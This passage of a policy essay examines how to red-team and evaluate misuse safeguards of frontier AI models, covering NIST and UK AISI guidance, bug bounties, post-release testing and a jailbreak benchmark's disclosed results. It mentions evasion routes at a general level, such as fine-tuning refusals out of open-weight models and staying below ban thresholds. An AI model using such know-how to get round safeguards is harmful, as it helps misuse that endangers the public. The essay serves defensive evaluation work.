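The draft also tells developers to make the testers' job easier by giving them at least as much information as an attacker would have, and by making up for any shortage of time or skill with extra access or simpler tasks. This is compatible with realistic conditions as long as the safeguards match the product's and only the testers get advantages.

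Bans are awkward to test because they are both a safeguard and an obstacle for testers. NIST suggests waiving the terms of service for red teams, which would remove the usual grounds for banning them. That makes the test more conservative, but the test then doesn't measure how much protection bans provide.

NIST says that developers who add safeguards in response to a risk should "consider re-assessing misuse risk prior to deployment" with another red-team exercise. This would cover the changes OpenAI made to GPT-5.5 after UK AISI's attack, but not a developer that relaxes a classifier because customers complained, even though the case for a new test is stronger there. A broader recommendation to keep reassessing safeguards might apply, but it doesn't call for a red team.

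The draft's list of what to record for each exercise has a similar gap. It includes the goal and the testers' expertise, resources, level of access and time, but doesn't explicitly include which safeguards were running, or which versions. Another list covers the safeguards that the developer has implemented, but a developer could complete both lists without showing whether the red team faced the same classifier as users.

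#### The UK's five steps

The AI Security Institute's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* sets out a plan for assessing safeguards:

1. The developer states what its safeguards have to achieve, which attackers it has in mind and what it is assuming.
2. It lists the safeguards it plans to use in the deployed system. These include "maintenance safeguards", which keep the others effective over time.
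3. It gathers evidence, for example from red teams, fixed sets of prompts and automated attacks. Outsiders either produce some of this evidence or review it.
4. It plans regular reassessments, because people will develop new jailbreaks.
5. It decides whether the evidence and the plan are good enough, and writes down why. Ideally, it has outsiders criticise this justification and publishes a version without the sensitive details.

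A template turns these principles into a list of questions for the developer. Useful answers would cover the requirements, the planned safeguards, the evidence and the schedule for reassessment. The AI Security Institute accepts that some details are commercially sensitive and that not everyone involved needs to see them.

The third step allows tests of all the safeguards together or of individual components, so a developer could follow the principles without ever testing its full product. The second step lets readers compare the safeguards planned for deployment with those the red team attacked, but only if the developer publishes both lists with version numbers.

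These practices are still developing. According to *Updates on AISI's work*, the AI Security Institute published in October 2026 its view of the technical practices that AI companies most urgently need and its plan for developing them with industry.

### Testing after release

Regular testing after release limits how long a weakened safeguard goes unnoticed. If a developer tests every three months and a classifier weakens at a random time between tests, the next test will begin about six weeks later on average.

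A bug bounty has no fixed dates, so how quickly participants find a weakness depends on how much time they spend searching. Suppose a weakness takes 200 hours of searching to find on average. If participants spend a combined 100 hours a week, they will find it in about two weeks. If they spend 5 hours a week, they will need about 40 weeks, and a competent quarterly test would probably find it first.

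A company that announces that nobody has claimed its bounty should also publish how many hours people spent trying. Without that figure, readers can't tell whether the safeguards are strong or the programme attracted very little work. Even a programme that attracts a lot of work misses the jailbreaks that people keep private.

NIST recommends bounties, a public policy on how to report flaws, and a promise not to sue or restrict researchers who follow that policy. It also advises developers to check their misuse detection periodically, including through red-teaming. Developers could do this by having a few testers sign up as ordinary customers without telling the staff who handle bans. The testers would face the current classifiers, the real sign-up rules and any mistakes the developer has made in putting the product together.

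Between scheduled tests, the developer should bring back the experts whenever it retrains a classifier or loosens its rules. For smaller changes, the quick check for missing moderation may be enough.

### What a published test should disclose

An attack success rate means little unless readers know what the testers attacked, what help they had and how much they tried. Wang and colleagues describe a red team that makes one brilliant attempt, succeeds and stops, which gives a success rate of 100%. If the team had also made 99 attempts that failed, the rate would be 1%, although the model would be exactly as vulnerable.

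*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) shows how much of this a publication can disclose. The researchers tested eight open-weight systems (models anyone can download) on 264 prompts selected across eleven kinds of harm, and recorded how often each system gave an unsafe answer. They then repeated the test with the prompts rewritten using known jailbreak techniques. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%.

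The systems differed widely around that average. For the three smallest, the increase was about 21 points. If all eight count equally, the average increase for the other five must be close to zero. Three of those five gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it. These three may be robust, or they may refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak or fail to understand the rewritten prompts. Because there are so few systems, Maple and colleagues treat the difference between small and large models as tentative.

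The table compares what the benchmark's summary and scope disclose with what someone assessing a deployed product would still need to know.

| Item | Disclosed | Still needed |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | On, as part of each model | How easily an attacker could remove it |
| Classifiers around the model | Not mentioned | Which ones a hosting company adds |
| Bans and identity checks | Not mentioned | What a hosting company requires and enforces |
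| Version and date | Benchmark version 1.0, October 2026 | Whether the product still uses the same model version |
| Testers' privileges | One text message per attempt, with no access to the model's internals | What people could do over a long conversation |
| Choice of attacks | Twelve known techniques, with results for eleven | How well a new or adapted attack would work |
| Flags | No figure | How soon a provider would notice the attacker |
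| Retest of the final configuration | Not mentioned | Whether the product's final safeguards withstand the same attacks |

Some of the gaps are reasonable. The benchmark is meant to compare models, not to test a company's bans. Maple and colleagues excluded one of the twelve techniques from the results because their automated grading couldn't handle it. They also withhold the exact attack prompts, but keep the evidence for authorised auditors and trusted researchers to review.

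Whether the benchmark understates the protection depends on how people get the model. If they use it through a company that adds good classifiers and bans abusers, it probably does. If they download it, they have no account to lose, and they can train the model to stop refusing. Wang and colleagues say that a few rounds of such training are generally enough to break the safeguards. For an attacker who can do this, the same benchmark overstates the protection.

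The entries on bans, flags and retesting matter most for a model that people can use only through its developer. The flags entry for OpenAI's 2025 work with UK AISI would be "many", without a number. The retesting entry for UK AISI's test of GPT-5.5's cybersecurity safeguards would be "attempted, but not completed".

A developer could publish nearly all of these entries without helping attackers. It may have a good reason to keep secret how many flags lead to a ban, since attackers who knew the number could stay just below it. It could still give the number to an outside auditor, as MLCommons does with its attack prompts.
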